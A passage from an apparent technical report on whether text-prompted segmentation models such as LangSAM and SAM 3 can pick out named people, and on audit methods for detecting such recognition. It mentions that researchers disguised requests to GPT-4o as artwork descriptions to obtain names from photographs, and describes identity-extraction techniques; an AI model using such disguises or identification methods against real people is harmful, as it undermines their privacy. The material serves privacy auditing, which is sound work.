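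This reply is good from the point of view of someone who appears in a photograph. It makes no difference to Prince William which part of the program found him, and a company that offers LangSAM to its customers is responsible for the whole program. The experiment gives such a company a reason to test what happens when users type in names.

A developer who wants to remove the ability needs to know which model it comes from. The remedies that Jankowski and colleagues suggest, such as filtering the training data or resetting certain neurons, would have to be applied to Grounding DINO. Retraining SAM on other photographs would not change the boxes Grounding DINO draws. Medeiros has since replaced the original SAM with SAM 2.1 but still uses Grounding DINO to find what the user describes. The upgrade can improve the outline around Prince William, but it does not affect whether Grounding DINO finds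 him.

### When finding celebrities is the aim

The International Digital Economy Academy (IDEA), a Chinese research institute that helped develop Grounding DINO, has since treated finding celebrities by name as a useful ability. *Referring to Any Person* (Jiang, Wu et al., 2025) lists it among five ways a user might refer to people in a picture, along with their attributes, position and interactions. Recognizing people by name is then intended in the detector, but someone who builds a product with it might not want this.

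Their benchmark includes 1,000 requests for celebrities and fictional characters. Marking everyone in the picture would give a precision of 14.4%. IDEA's later detector DINO-X had a precision of 48.0% and a recall of 94.1%. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images and can also locate objects, had a precision of 81.9% and a recall of 80.3%. These scores also depend on how closely the boxes fit, so they may understate how often the models found the right person.

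The scores are not directly comparable with LangSAM's. Jiang and colleagues collected celebrity pictures through Bing, which tends to return photographs in which the person is prominent, so a model might do well by choosing whoever is largest or nearest the centre. The grid of nine faces avoids this problem because the faces are all about the same size and the researchers varied their positions.

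Jiang and colleagues also introduced a score that penalises a model for marking too many people. If the model draws more boxes than there are correct people for a request, the score multiplies that request's F1 by the number of correct people divided by the number of boxes. (The paper refers to the total number of people in the image, but its results fit only the number of correct people.) Marking all nine faces in LangSAM's test would then score 2.2% instead of 20%, while Burrell's 48.1% would fall to roughly 20%. The penalty makes it much easier to tell a selective system from one that marks everybody.

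The benchmark also includes requests that match nobody in the picture, though these use descriptions instead of names. For example, a request might be for a person in a red hat when the only hat is blue. DINO-X correctly marked nobody in 36.0% of these cases, and Qwen2.5-VL in only 7.1%. If the models behave similarly with names, they would usually draw a box around a stranger when the named person is not in the picture.

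## Newer segmentation models that understand language

SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, processes the user's text itself, whereas in LangSAM, SAM never received the name the user typed. SAM 3's text and image encoders learned together from captioned pictures, as CLIP's did, so the model may have inherited links between names and faces from them. SAM 3 also calculates a separate score for whether the requested thing is in the picture. If that score is low, the model returns nothing, even when it has located the right person.

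### From a phrase to a mask inside SAM 3

Meta designed SAM 3 to take a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and mark every object that fits it. A person's full name is also a short noun phrase, so the input format allows a user to type "Maria Lund".

The name first goes to the text encoder of the Perception Encoder, which pairs a text encoder with an image encoder. Meta pre-trained the pair with the contrastive method used for CLIP, on 5.4 billion image-text pairs, more than 13 times as many as CLIP used. The image encoder turns the picture into a 72 by 72 grid of embeddings, which do not yet depend on the prompt.

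A fusion encoder then uses the word embeddings to adjust the image embeddings in six rounds. Afterward, the embedding for a patch of Lund's face can depend on whether the user typed "Maria Lund" or "bus".

Finally, a decoder compares the adjusted image and the prompt with 200 object queries, each a learned list of numbers that gathers information about one possible object. For each query, the model predicts a box, a mask and a score for how well the object matches the phrase. Most queries match nothing and should get low scores.

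The two encoders, which were pre-trained together, contain about 750 million of SAM 3's roughly 850 million parameters. When Carion and colleagues replaced the text encoder with one trained only on text, the score on their benchmark fell from 43.2 to 38.1. This drop shows that SAM 3 benefits from learned links between words and images. The benchmark covers areas such as food, sports equipment and crowded scenes but has no section for named people, so the result doesn't show whether those links include people's names.

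Some of those links may have changed after pre-training. Meta trained both encoders for about 95,000 more steps on segmentation data, with initial learning rates of 0.0005 for the image encoder and 0.0001 for the text encoder. These rates are 25 and 5 times LLaVA-1.5's, and the training took about 18 times as many steps, so SAM 3's encoders were far from frozen. But the segmentation data may also have included names, which could have preserved or strengthened the links.

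### How the presence score can suppress a correct match

SAM 3 splits the decision about each object into two probabilities:

s_i = q_i × p

The presence score p is the estimated probability that the requested thing is somewhere in the image. The query score q_i is the estimated probability that object i matches the phrase, assuming the thing is present. The final score s_i is their product, and SAM 3 normally keeps objects that score at least 0.5.

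Suppose a photograph shows Maria Lund with another woman and a man, and the user types "Maria Lund". The invented scores below show how a small change in p can decide the outcome.

| Person | Query score | Final score if p = 0.50 | Final score if p = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Lund | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Other woman | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Man | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With a presence score of 0.50, SAM 3 returns no mask, although it has clearly separated Lund from the others. With a presence score of 0.60, it marks only her. If the presence score is below 0.5, even a perfect query score cannot produce a mask.

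The model multiplies every query score by the same presence score, so their order never changes. A tester who can read these internal scores could see that Lund ranks first in both cases, but a user who receives only masks would see a failure in one and a success in the other.

However, a high query score alone does not show recognition. In the training stage that introduces the presence score, Meta trains the query scores only on images that contain the requested thing. That stage does not train the model to give strangers low query scores in images without Lund, because the presence score is supposed to reject those images entirely.

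Carion and colleagues found that SAM 3 needed difficult examples to learn when to return nothing. They added "hard negatives", phrases for things that are not in the picture but that an earlier version of the model drew masks for anyway. Without hard negatives, the model scored 0.44 on a measure of how well it judged whether a thing was present, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With 30 per image, it scored 0.68.

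### People and names in the training data

To organise its vocabulary, Meta built a list of 22.4 million concepts from Wikidata, a public database with entries for things, places and people. It selected broad entries such as "Human" and included everything classified under them. The category "humans" has 11.0 million entries, almost half the list. Occupations and fictional characters have separate categories, and there are not millions of kinds of human, so nearly all of these entries are probably individual people, although Meta does not state this.

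An entry in the list is not necessarily a training example. Meta used the list to track which concepts its data covered, to propose negative phrases and to find new concepts. In one phase, it searched for pictures of concepts that a language model judged common, and of all concepts under food, drink and sports equipment. Carion and colleagues do not describe a similar search for pictures of named people.

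Names are more likely to have entered through alt-text, the descriptions that websites attach to images. Meta extracted noun phrases from alt-text for part of its main dataset and for a synthetic dataset of 39.4 million images. A person's name could become one of these phrases, as with the captions behind Grounding DINO's training data.

For the synthetic dataset, an earlier version of SAM 3 proposed a mask for each phrase, and language models trained as "AI verifiers" checked the result. As with GLIP's boxes, a name could be matched to the right person without either model being able to recognize that person. No human checked this dataset, which contains 38 million different phrases.

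Meta cleaned the phrases by removing those that were too vague to mark and those on a fixed list that included harmful ones. It also removed possessives from phrases, which might turn "Maria Lund's dress" into "dress". The paper describes no rule for people's names. Other proper names remained, as in "the Malaysian Air Boeing 737-800", one of the published phrases for a synthetic image.

The method for choosing hard negatives could even have rewarded recognition of individuals. Meta generated some of them by finding a phrase's entry in the Wikidata list and proposing related entries. For a picture of a Siamese cat, this might produce "tabby cat". If a picture were labelled with a footballer's name, the method might propose another footballer's name, and the model would have to learn to tell the two apart. This follows from the published method, but the paper gives no example involving people.

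Meta's safety measures for SAM 3 targeted offensive and subjective descriptions of people rather than recognition of individuals. During training, Meta added slurs and subjective descriptions, such as "a smart person" and "a dull person", as negative phrases. In the model card, a summary of the model's intended uses and risks, Meta warns against using SAM 3 for subjective judgements about people. The data card describes how annotators worked, including instructions to reject objectionable content and flag offensive phrases. Neither card mentions faces or people's names, so it is unclear whether Meta filtered out names, tested for them or did not consider the question.

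### "Identity" in SAM 3 does not mean a person's name

The detector, which Carion and colleagues call "identity agnostic", should respond the same way to everything that fits the phrase. The tracker then distinguishes between the matches in a video.

Identity here means being the same object in different frames, so even a car or a cow has one.

The phrase "identity agnostic" describes how the detector is meant to behave, not how it performed in a test for recognition. The design also does little to prevent someone from typing a name to pick out a person. If the training data contain the phrase "Maria Lund", the detector can treat it as a category with one member, just as it treats "player" as a category with many.

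Both components use the same image encoder, which Meta froze before training the tracker. The encoder's embeddings must therefore contain some information that helps tell similar objects apart. Meta also tried a tracker that links objects by comparing their visual features. On a test with YouTube videos, it scored 77.0 out of 100 for linking objects correctly over time, compared with 81.7 for SAM 3's own tracker. But these scores are weak evidence about faces, because they cover all kinds of objects and a person usually wears the same clothes throughout a short clip.

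### Concepts that SAM 3 locates but does not return

*SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (Wu, Liu and Zhen, November 2026) found that the presence score often blocks things that other parts of SAM 3 can locate. The researchers compared two of the model's outputs. The instance path runs through the object queries and produces a separate mask for each object. The semantic path produces a single map showing how strongly each part of the picture matches the phrase. SAM 3 normally applies the presence score to both, but the researchers read the semantic map before this step.

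One study ran the unmodified SAM 3 on 15 test sets with a total of 31,175 images. The prompts included "shadow", "mirror", "camouflaged object" and "edges", as well as ordinary category names, which the study calls "Identity" prompts because they specify what kind of thing an object is. On a typical test set with ordinary category names, SAM 3 returned at least one object for 99% of the images. On a typical set with prompts about how an object relates to its surroundings, such as "camouflaged object", it did so for 2%.

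The table shows four of the test sets. The last three columns show the overlap between the model's map and the correct one, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). For the middle of these three columns, the researchers set the presence score to 1 and changed nothing else.

| Prompt and test set | Images with a detection | Instance path, normal | Instance path, presence set to 1 | Semantic path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
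| "Camouflaged object", COD10K | 2% | 0.010 | 0.469 | 0.473 |
| "Camouflaged object", NC4K | 4% | 0.023 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| "Salient object", ECSSD | 2% | 0.009 | 0.410 | 0.483 |
| "Salient object", PASCAL-S | 3% | 0.015 | 0.188 | 0.249 |

On COD10K, the change raised the overlap almost to the level of the semantic path. The model had found much of the correct area, but the presence score had suppressed it. The gain on PASCAL-S was smaller, and even the semantic path was not very accurate there.

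Wording also made a large difference. On pictures of transparent objects, SAM 3 detected something in 93% of the images when given the word "glass", but in only 1% when given "see-through object". The semantic maps were nearly as accurate for "see-through object" (0.840 overlap) as for "glass" (0.878). SAM 3 might similarly return a mask for a singer's stage name but not for their legal name.

Wu and colleagues show that an empty output is weak evidence that SAM 3 cannot connect a phrase with part of a picture. They did not test people's names, so their results do not show that the model can connect a name with a face. That would require a semantic map that highlights the named person more than the others in a group, and highlights someone else when the name changes.

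Setting the presence score to 1 also makes SAM 3 more likely to return masks for concepts that aren't in the image. Across the tests, the share of present concepts for which it returned something rose from 35.9% to 90.5%, but the share of absent concepts for which it correctly returned nothing fell from 99.6% to 22.4%. With names, the same change might reveal some hidden recognition and also produce many masks of strangers.

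No one appears to have published a test of SAM 3 or SAM 3.1 with the names of real people. SAM 3.1 has a newly trained detector, but in the November study it accepted and rejected prompts in almost the same pattern as SAM 3. Testing one model with names would therefore probably help predict how the other behaves.

SAM 3 on its own may be weak at recognizing individuals. Carion and colleagues acknowledge that it performs poorly on fine distinctions outside its training data, such as types of aircraft, and telling one actor from another is at least as fine. But the scale of the pre-training and the use of alt-text are reasons to expect better recognition, especially of the most photographed people.

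### When a language model chooses the person

SAM 3 can be used to segment a named person without having learned any names, if another model can identify the person. Meta demonstrated a system called SAM 3 Agent, in which a multimodal language model, one that processes both images and text, uses SAM 3 as a tool. *SAM3-I* (2025) explains that the language model turns a long instruction into short noun phrases, and a language model then checks and refines the masks that SAM 3 returns.

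The language model receives the picture with SAM 3's masks drawn on it and numbered. It can request masks for another phrase, examine the masks one at a time, select some as the answer, or report that nothing matches. Difficult requests can take up to 60 steps.

In one of Meta's examples, the user asked for "the stronger Mario" in a picture of pixel-art figures resembling the video game character. SAM 3 returned nothing for "stronger Mario" or for "Mario". The language model then tried "pixel character". SAM 3 returned four masks, and the language model selected the second as the stronger Mario.

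The same procedure could work for a real person. If SAM 3 returned nothing for "Maria Lund", the language model could prompt it with "woman" and select Lund from the results. Her name would no longer affect the presence score, which would only estimate whether the picture contained a woman.

The Mario example is a single case with a fictional character, but there is better evidence that language models can do this part of the task. Jiang and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to find celebrities and fictional characters by name, and it did well. Meta ran SAM 3 Agent with several language models, including this one. The two tests used different instructions, and SAM 3 Agent might refuse or misinterpret a request to find someone by name. Still, a developer who connects SAM 3 to this model should assume that the combination can find some famous people.

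Jiang and colleagues also built their own system, RexSeek, which uses a multimodal language model to find people from a description. They trained it on HumanRef, a dataset with 103,028 descriptions of people, including some that use real names or character names.

LISA and Sa2VA connect the language model to the segmentation component more closely than SAM 3 Agent does. The language model includes a special marker in its answer, and a mask decoder uses the marker's embedding to draw the mask. The embedding can carry information about which person to segment without a phrase such as "woman". A developer cannot read this embedding the way they can read the phrases that SAM 3 Agent sends to SAM 3.

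These systems also differ in how often they return nothing when the requested thing is absent. Wu and colleagues measured this with camouflaged objects, salient objects and ordinary categories.

| System | Returned something when the concept was present | Returned nothing when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 35.9% | 99.6% |
| SAM 3 Agent with Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.9% | 60.3% |
| LISA, 7-billion-parameter version | 100.0% | 8.1% |
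| Sa2VA, 8-billion-parameter version | 99.8% | 14.2% |

The first column counts any output, whether or not it marks the right area, so LISA's 100% means only that it always marked something. If LISA and Sa2VA responded to names as they did to these concepts, they would mark something in most pictures that didn't show the named person. That would make them unreliable for finding someone in a crowd, but a user could also mistake a stranger for the person they were looking for.

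Searching with a language model is also much slower. In the same study, SAM 3 took 0.144 seconds per request and SAM 3 Agent took 26.7 seconds. At these speeds, checking one frame per second from a day of video would take SAM 3 about three and a half hours and SAM 3 Agent almost 27 days. An operator could shorten the search by using SAM 3 to discard frames without people, or by running several copies at once. A 27-second wait would deter almost no one from searching a single photograph.

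## Testing a model for knowledge of individuals

An auditor may want to know whether a particular photograph was in the training data, whether a particular person was in the training data, or whether the model can recognise that person now. The answers can differ. If the data included a photograph of Maria Lund captioned "film premiere", both the photograph and the person were there, but the caption contained no name for the model to learn. A model that did learn her name may have lost it in fine-tuning. Face recognition software can match two photographs of someone who was never in its training data.

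Someone who fears that a stranger will pick them out of street footage needs to know whether the model can recognize them. Researchers have spent more time on questions about training data, but several of their methods also help test recognition.

### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs to a system and observe its outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect and alter its internal workings, such as its parameters. Outside-the-box access gives them information about how the system was developed, including documentation and training data. The paper concludes that auditors must state which access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret the results properly.

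| What the auditor has | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|
| Masks only | Whether typing a name changes who the system marks |
| Scores for each box or object | Whether the named person ranks first, even if the system returns no mask |
| Image and text embeddings | Which name fits a face best, and whether two faces match |
| Parameters | What a linear probe can extract, and what changes when another component replaces the original |
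| Training data | Whether the captions contain the person's name |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system. Finding "Maria Lund" in the captions does not provide such evidence, since the model may never have learned the name.

### Was this photograph in the training data?

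*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced membership inference, the standard test for whether a given example was in a model's training data. Models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on, and Shokri and colleagues trained a second model to detect this difference. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where merely being in the training data can reveal that someone was a patient.

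In *Segmentations-Leak*, He, Rahimian and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to segmenters for street scenes. They first trained their own segmenter to study how its errors on training pictures differed from its errors on other pictures. They then compared the target model's output with the correct label for each pixel, gave maps of the errors to a classifier one patch at a time, and averaged the results. They skipped patches that were too easy to segment, such as the middle of a road.

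The best version reached an AUC of 0.949, which means it scored a randomly chosen training picture higher than a randomly chosen picture the segmenter had not trained on about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the method does not depend on who is in the picture, and could work just as well on an empty street. A high score for a photograph of Lund would mean only that the segmenter had probably trained on that photograph.

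In *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models*, Ko, Jin and colleagues (2023) used the similarity CLIP computes between a picture and its caption to infer whether the pair was in the training data. On three models trained on LAION-400M, the AUC was 0.75 to 0.79, but the method found only 5% to 8% of the training pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. A second method, which trained a classifier using pairs that the model could not have seen, found 72% to 76%. An auditor might collect such pairs from pages posted after the model's release.

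In the evaluation, however, the training pairs came from LAION and the other pairs came from different datasets, so the classifier may have learned partly to tell the datasets apart. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that this problem can be serious. Their simple programs never queried the model, yet they beat the best published attack on each of eight evaluation datasets. The creators of one of these datasets, LAION-MI, had translated foreign captions into English and selected pairs that were hard to tell apart on average. A search for telltale words still found 8.9% of the training pairs at a false positive rate of 1%, while the best attack on the model found 2.5%.

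Even with better datasets, an auditor could not say how often the test wrongly indicates that a developer trained on a photograph. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this would require knowing how the model would have behaved without the photograph, and nobody can retrain a large commercial model to find out. Rezaei and Liu (2022) add in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that the tests often flag images that closely resemble a training example, perhaps including another shot from the same premiere.

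That confusion matters less to an auditor interested in the person. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that large models usually see each example only a few times, which leaves a weak trace, so researchers have begun to combine evidence from many examples. An auditor testing for knowledge of a person would naturally combine evidence from different photographs of that person.

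### The Identity Inference Attack

Hintersdorf and colleagues used this approach for the test that found most of the celebrities they had added to CLIP's training data. The auditor needs some photographs of the person, the person's name, and a model that scores how well a picture fits a text. The procedure is:

1. Make a list of candidate names that includes the true one.
2. Put each name into a phrase, such as "a photo of [name]".
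3. For each photograph, record the name whose phrase gets the highest score.
4. Find the name that won for the most photographs.
5. Repeat this with other phrases, and count the phrases for which the true name came out on top. If the count reaches a chosen threshold, conclude that the person was in the training data.

Hintersdorf and colleagues used up to 30 photographs, 1,000 names and 21 phrases, including "[name] at a gala", and set the threshold at one phrase. They made the names by combining popular American first names with common American surnames.

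The test made few mistakes on the researchers' own small models, where it could be checked against a control group of 100 celebrities. It was also run on three models trained on LAION-400M, using 144 people whose names appeared in fewer than 300 captions, and it found over 69% of them on each model.

The test wrongly flagged nobody on these models, but the researchers could try it on only eight people who were not in LAION-400M. All 507 celebrities for whom they had enough photographs were in the dataset. They then looked up 18 European actors who seemed unlikely to appear on English-language websites, and ten of those were in it too. Finding no false positives among eight people is weak evidence. Even if the true false positive rate were 31%, a test of eight people would produce none about once in 20 tries, because 0.69^8 ≈ 0.05.

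### What repetition adds

Suppose a model knows nothing about Lund and picks one of 1,000 names at random for each photograph. With 30 photographs, the chance of at least one correct pick is about 3%, which is too high for a single match to mean much. The chance of two or more is

1 − 0.999^30 − 30 × 0.001 × 0.999^29 ≈ 0.0004

or about one in 2,300. Three or more correct picks would happen about four times in a million.

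But the vote in step 4 does not require two correct picks. Some name always wins, and if all 1,000 names are equally likely, the true one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, whether the auditor has 3 photographs or 30. With 21 phrases and a threshold of one, the test could therefore flag up to about 2% of absent people by chance. (Hintersdorf and colleagues give a much smaller probability, (1/1000)^k for k matching photographs, but this is the chance that k particular photographs all match.) An auditor who wants additional photographs to reduce chance matches should also set a minimum number of photographs for which the true name must win.

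More photographs also make real knowledge easier to detect. If the model picks the right name for 10% of Lund's pictures and spreads its other answers across the list, her name should get about three votes out of 30, which is usually enough to win.

### Models do not guess evenly

A model trained without any photographs of Maria Lund may still associate "Maria" with women and "Lund" with Scandinavians. Suppose only five of the 1,000 names suit a blonde woman of her age, and the model picks evenly among those five. It will choose "Maria Lund" for about six of the 30 photographs, and the chance of two or more correct picks rises from 0.04% to 99%. If the model is biased towards her name among the five, it may choose it every time. Extra photographs do not help, because the same bias affects each one.

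Hintersdorf and colleagues recommend choosing candidate names that are culturally similar to the true one. Their own list was entirely American, though, so a European actor's name could have stood out.

Zhang and colleagues explain when a ranking of this kind gives a reliable error rate. If someone draws the true item at random from a list of |X| items, and the model had no chance to learn it, the probability that it ranks among the top k is at most k/|X|. This bound does not apply to Lund, because her name is not a random draw from the auditor's list. Her name and her appearance are both related to her sex, her age and where her family comes from.

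A developer could meet the condition by planting a test case before training. For example, the developer could pick one of 1,000 names at random and add a few pictures of a computer-generated face with that name to the training data. If the name later ranks first among the 1,000 for new pictures of the face, the chance of this happening by luck is at most 1 in 1,000. The result would show how readily the model learns names in general, but not whether it has learned Lund's.

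For real people, the auditor has to measure the uneven guessing by running the same test on people who were not in the training data. This comparison group should resemble the people under test in sex, age, origin and style of photograph, and it should include many more than eight people.

### Picking one name out of a million

In *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, Webster and Furon (2025) ran a much larger test, using photographs of about 8,000 people from VGGFace2, a face dataset with several hundred pictures of each person. The names of about 7,000 of these people appeared more than ten times in the captions of LAION-2B, and the other 1,000 people served as controls. For false names, Webster and Furon collected the titles of about a million Wikipedia articles on living people.

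They first repeated the Identity Inference Attack with lists of different lengths. To keep computation constant, they used fewer phrases or photographs with the longer lists. The table shows the share of people the test found at a false positive rate of 0.25%.

| CLIP model trained on LAION-2B | 1,000 names | 20,000 names | About a million names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 13.5% | 24.5% | 25.9% |
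| ConvNeXt-XXLarge | 21.4% | 23.9% | 25.1% |
| ViT-H-14 | 19.6% | 36.0% | 36.4% |
| ViT-G-14 | 16.7% | 22.9% | 34.6% |

Longer lists of names can help, even though they give the model more ways to be wrong. On a short list, a person's name may be the only one that suggests a certain origin, so the model can pick it without recognizing the face. Webster and Furon believe that such cases caused false positives with the shorter list. The exact figures are uncertain, because a rate of 0.25% among 1,000 controls is only two or three people. At a false positive rate of 1%, the longer lists helped less, and ViT-B-32 did slightly worse with a million names than with 1,000.

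The main test, identity extraction, starts with photographs of someone whose name the auditor doesn't know. The program counts how often each name on a list is the model's top match, and accepts the most frequent name only if the ratio of its count to the runner-up's is high enough. If "Maria Lund" were the top match 40% of the time and the next name 5%, the ratio would be 8. Mistakes usually occurred when several names had similar counts, often because they shared a first name or surname.

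With ViT-G-14 and all the photographs, this method named 32.5% of the people while keeping 99.5% of its answers correct. With ten photographs per person, it named 18.7%. For ViT-H-14, the share was 0.65% at this precision but 38.6% at 95%. At 99.5% precision, only one answer in 200 can be wrong, so a few confident errors can greatly lower the score of a model that can recognize many people.

Webster and Furon also tried to identify people without the list. They showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a single photograph and disguised the purpose of the request, for example by asking it to describe the subject of an artwork. They requested about ten names per picture, and the right name was among them for 52.5% of the people. After they used CLIP to check the answers against 10,000 additional names, 22.3% remained at 95% precision. This result matters for any segmentation system in which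 a language model chooses the person and the segmenter only draws the outline.

Another experiment tested whether the model relied on the face to name people. With the ordinary photographs, ViT-G-14 named 44.8% of the people at 95% precision. This fell to 25.9% when the researchers cropped the pictures tightly to the face, and to 0.03% when they blurred the face heavily. The pictures were close-ups with little background, so the model had few other cues to use. Still, this is much better evidence of face recognition than the celebrity study, in which the models kept most of their correct answers when the faces were pixelated.

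### Tests that need only a name

An auditor who tests a model for knowledge of a private person may have to upload that person's photographs, which could itself harm the person's privacy. *TUNI* (Li, Cheng and Jia, 2024) describes a test for CLIP that uses only the name. The test starts with an image of random noise and changes it in 1,000 small steps to bring CLIP's embedding of the image closer to its embedding of the name. It repeats this 100 times from different starting points, then records how close the images came on average and how much their embeddings varied.

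For comparison, the program does the same with 50 strings of gibberish, such as "D2;l-NOXRT", which almost certainly never appeared in a caption. It trains four anomaly detectors on these results. If at least three of them flag the results for a name as different, the program classifies that person as having been in the training data.

Li and colleagues tested this on models from Hintersdorf and colleagues, with the same 100 celebrities in the training data and 100 outside it.

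| Model | Training photographs per person | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 86.3% | 98.2% | 91.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 75 | 86.4% | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| ResNet-50x4 | 1 | 86.1% | 97.5% | 93.6% |
| ResNet-50x4 | 75 | 87.1% | 99.2% | 94.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 70.9% | 63.9% | 68.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75 | 71.8% | 63.7% | 69.5% |

The precision and recall imply that TUNI wrongly flagged about 16 of the 100 absent people on ResNet-50 and 26 on ViT-B/32. The photo-based test wrongly flagged fewer than two. Li and colleagues report that TUNI outperformed the photo-based test, but they gave that test only three photographs per person instead of 30.

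The number of training photographs barely affected TUNI's results, but it greatly affected those of the photo-based test. TUNI may be detecting that the text encoder has seen a name, which may take fewer examples than learning a face. If so, its results are better evidence of whether a name was in the training captions than of whether the model recognizes the person. It is also unclear what access TUNI needs. Li and colleagues assume an auditor who can only query the model, but they adjust the images by gradient descent, which normally requires access to the model's parameters.

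Gibberish is a poor substitute for the name of an unknown person. A real name that the model has never seen still looks like a name, so the model may respond to it differently than to "D2;l-NOXRT" for that reason alone. In NAMESAKES, a study of image generators, Alper and colleagues used a better control. They replaced each part of a celebrity's name with the most similarly spelled name that began with the same letter, so "Jodie Foster" became "Jolie Fuster".

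They then had each generator make four portraits for every name, and used face recognition software to turn each portrait into an embedding e_i. With ē as the average of the four, the spread is

δ = (1/4) Σ_i |e_i − ē|²

A generator that has memorised a face tends to draw the same person four times, so δ is small. Given an unfamiliar name, it tends to invent a different face each time. A second measure compares each name's average face with those of other names, since invented faces often look alike. Neither measure requires a photograph of the real person.

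Using both measures separated real names from altered ones with an AUC of 0.86 for the generator SDXL-Base and 0.77 to 0.79 for three others. For the more famous half of the people, the AUC was 0.95 for SDXL-Base and 0.84 to 0.89 for the other three. Some of these generators produce similar images for any name, which makes a small spread less informative.

A segmenter does not generate faces, so δ cannot be used to test it. An auditor could instead measure consistency by checking whether the segmenter selects the same person for a given name in many different group photographs. The test with altered names can be used unchanged. If the segmenter selects Jodie Foster as often for "Jolie Fuster" as for her real name, it has not recognised her. The auditor should check the altered names first, because some may suggest a different sex or origin, or, like "Jolie", a different celebrity.

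### Controls for a segmentation audit

An audit that combines these methods can avoid the main weaknesses of Jankowski and colleagues' celebrity grid. Each control below rules out a different explanation for a correct mask.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Other people in the picture who match the named person in sex, age, hair and dress | The system uses general traits that the name suggests |
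| Invented names similar to the real one | Something in the person's photographs attracts any name of that kind |
| Names of other celebrities, and descriptions such as "film actress" | The system looks for famous or glamorous people |
| Unknown real people, tested with their own names | Names and faces often go together without recognition |
| Photographs newer than the model | The system remembers a particular picture |
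| Pictures without the named person | The system marks somebody regardless |

The test picture should use new photographs of everyone in it, not just of the person under test. Das and colleagues found detectable differences even between texts written one month apart, and new photographs may differ from old ones because cameras or fashions have changed. If only Lund's photograph were new, the system might single it out because of such differences.

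The unknown people should be volunteers who have few captioned pictures online. Asking them how many they have is more reliable than searching the training data for their names, since a search would miss nicknames and misspellings.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor tests a system that, like LangSAM, combines a text-prompted detector with SAM. The auditor makes 200 grids, each with Lund and five other women of about her age and style. The auditor has access to the system's internal scores and can record which face scores highest for each prompt. Random guessing would put Lund first in about 33 grids, or 16.7%. The results here are invented.

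| Prompt | Grids in which Lund ranks first |
|---|---|
| "Maria Lund" | 92 (46%) |
| "film actress" | 56 (28%) |
| "Nina Falk", another film star | 52 (26%) |
| "Marta Lunde", an invented name | 44 (22%) |

The phrase "film actress" alone puts Lund first in 28% of the grids, presumably because she looks more like a film star than the others do. Her name raises that by 18 percentage points, which is a fairer estimate of how well the system recognizes Lund herself than the 29-point gain over guessing.

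To find out how often such a gap arises without recognition, the auditor repeats the procedure with 99 volunteers, each with their own name, an invented name and a description of their job. Suppose the largest gap among them is 9 points. If Lund were no different from the volunteers, she would have a 1% chance of having the largest gap of all 100 people. This is again the ranking argument of Zhang and colleagues, and it holds only if she is comparable to the volunteers. Little-known stage actors would therefore make better volunteers than office workers.

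The auditor next replaces one component at a time. With a different version of SAM, Lund still ranks first in 92 grids, because the detector calculates the scores. With a similar detector trained only on category labels, without web captions, she ranks first in 37 grids, or 18.5%. The knowledge of Lund therefore depends on the original detector, and probably on the web captions used to train it.

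The second detector also serves as what *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls a "blind" model, one that could not have learned from the data in question. The researchers run the same test on the blind model and count only the target model's excess accuracy as a signal. If the blind detector had also put Lund first in 92 grids, the auditor would have to look for a flaw in the pictures.

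Replacing parts is harder in SAM 3 because its text and image encoders were trained together. A new text encoder would produce embeddings that the rest of the model could not use, so recognition would fail regardless of which part held the knowledge. The auditor could instead run the Identity Inference Attack on versions of both encoders from before and after Meta trained them for segmentation. For SAM 3 Agent, it may be enough to read the phrases that the language model sends to SAM 3. If the only phrase is "woman", the result did not depend on SAM 3 linking Lund's name to her appearance.

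Finally, the auditor makes 200 grids without Lund and lets the system return masks as usual. Suppose it marks somebody in 130 of them, or 65%, and marks Lund in 60% of the grids that include her. If she appears in one of every 1,000 street photographs and the rates are the same there, fewer than one in 1,000 masks will be on her. The system would have learned something about Lund, but it would be almost useless for finding her and quite likely to mark a stranger as her.

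### What a negative result leaves open

Suppose an auditor tests a random sample of 100 people from the training data and finds no sign that the system recognises any of them. The system could still recognise as many as 3% of the people in the data, or 30,000 out of a million, since a sample of 100 would miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). A negative result would be more reassuring if the auditor tested only celebrities, because models usually learn the names of famous people first. A negative result for volunteers with few pictures online gives no reassurance about celebrities.

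The result also applies only to the prompts the auditor tried. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that a model might link a face to a film role, an occupation, a place of residence or a social media username, and removing the person's name from the captions would not remove those links. Testing only the prompt "Maria Lund" would miss a segmenter that responds instead to the name of her best-known character.

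An auditor who sees only masks can miss even more. SAM 3's presence score can suppress the mask of an object the model correctly located. A developer who later changes this score or lowers a threshold could expose knowledge the audit missed. Anyone who can download the model can do the same, or fine-tune it on a few labelled photographs. An audit based only on masks is therefore too weak to support a claim that a model with public parameters cannot recognise people.

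Models can also retain details that their task never requires. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained a model to identify people in photographs printed with a "favorite number" that was irrelevant to the answer. The paper then compared the model's loss on a photograph with the correct number and on the same photograph with another person's number. After 100 passes through the training data, this comparison detected the correct number with an AUC of about 0.70. Testing only whether the model named the right person would not have revealed that it had retained any of the numbers.

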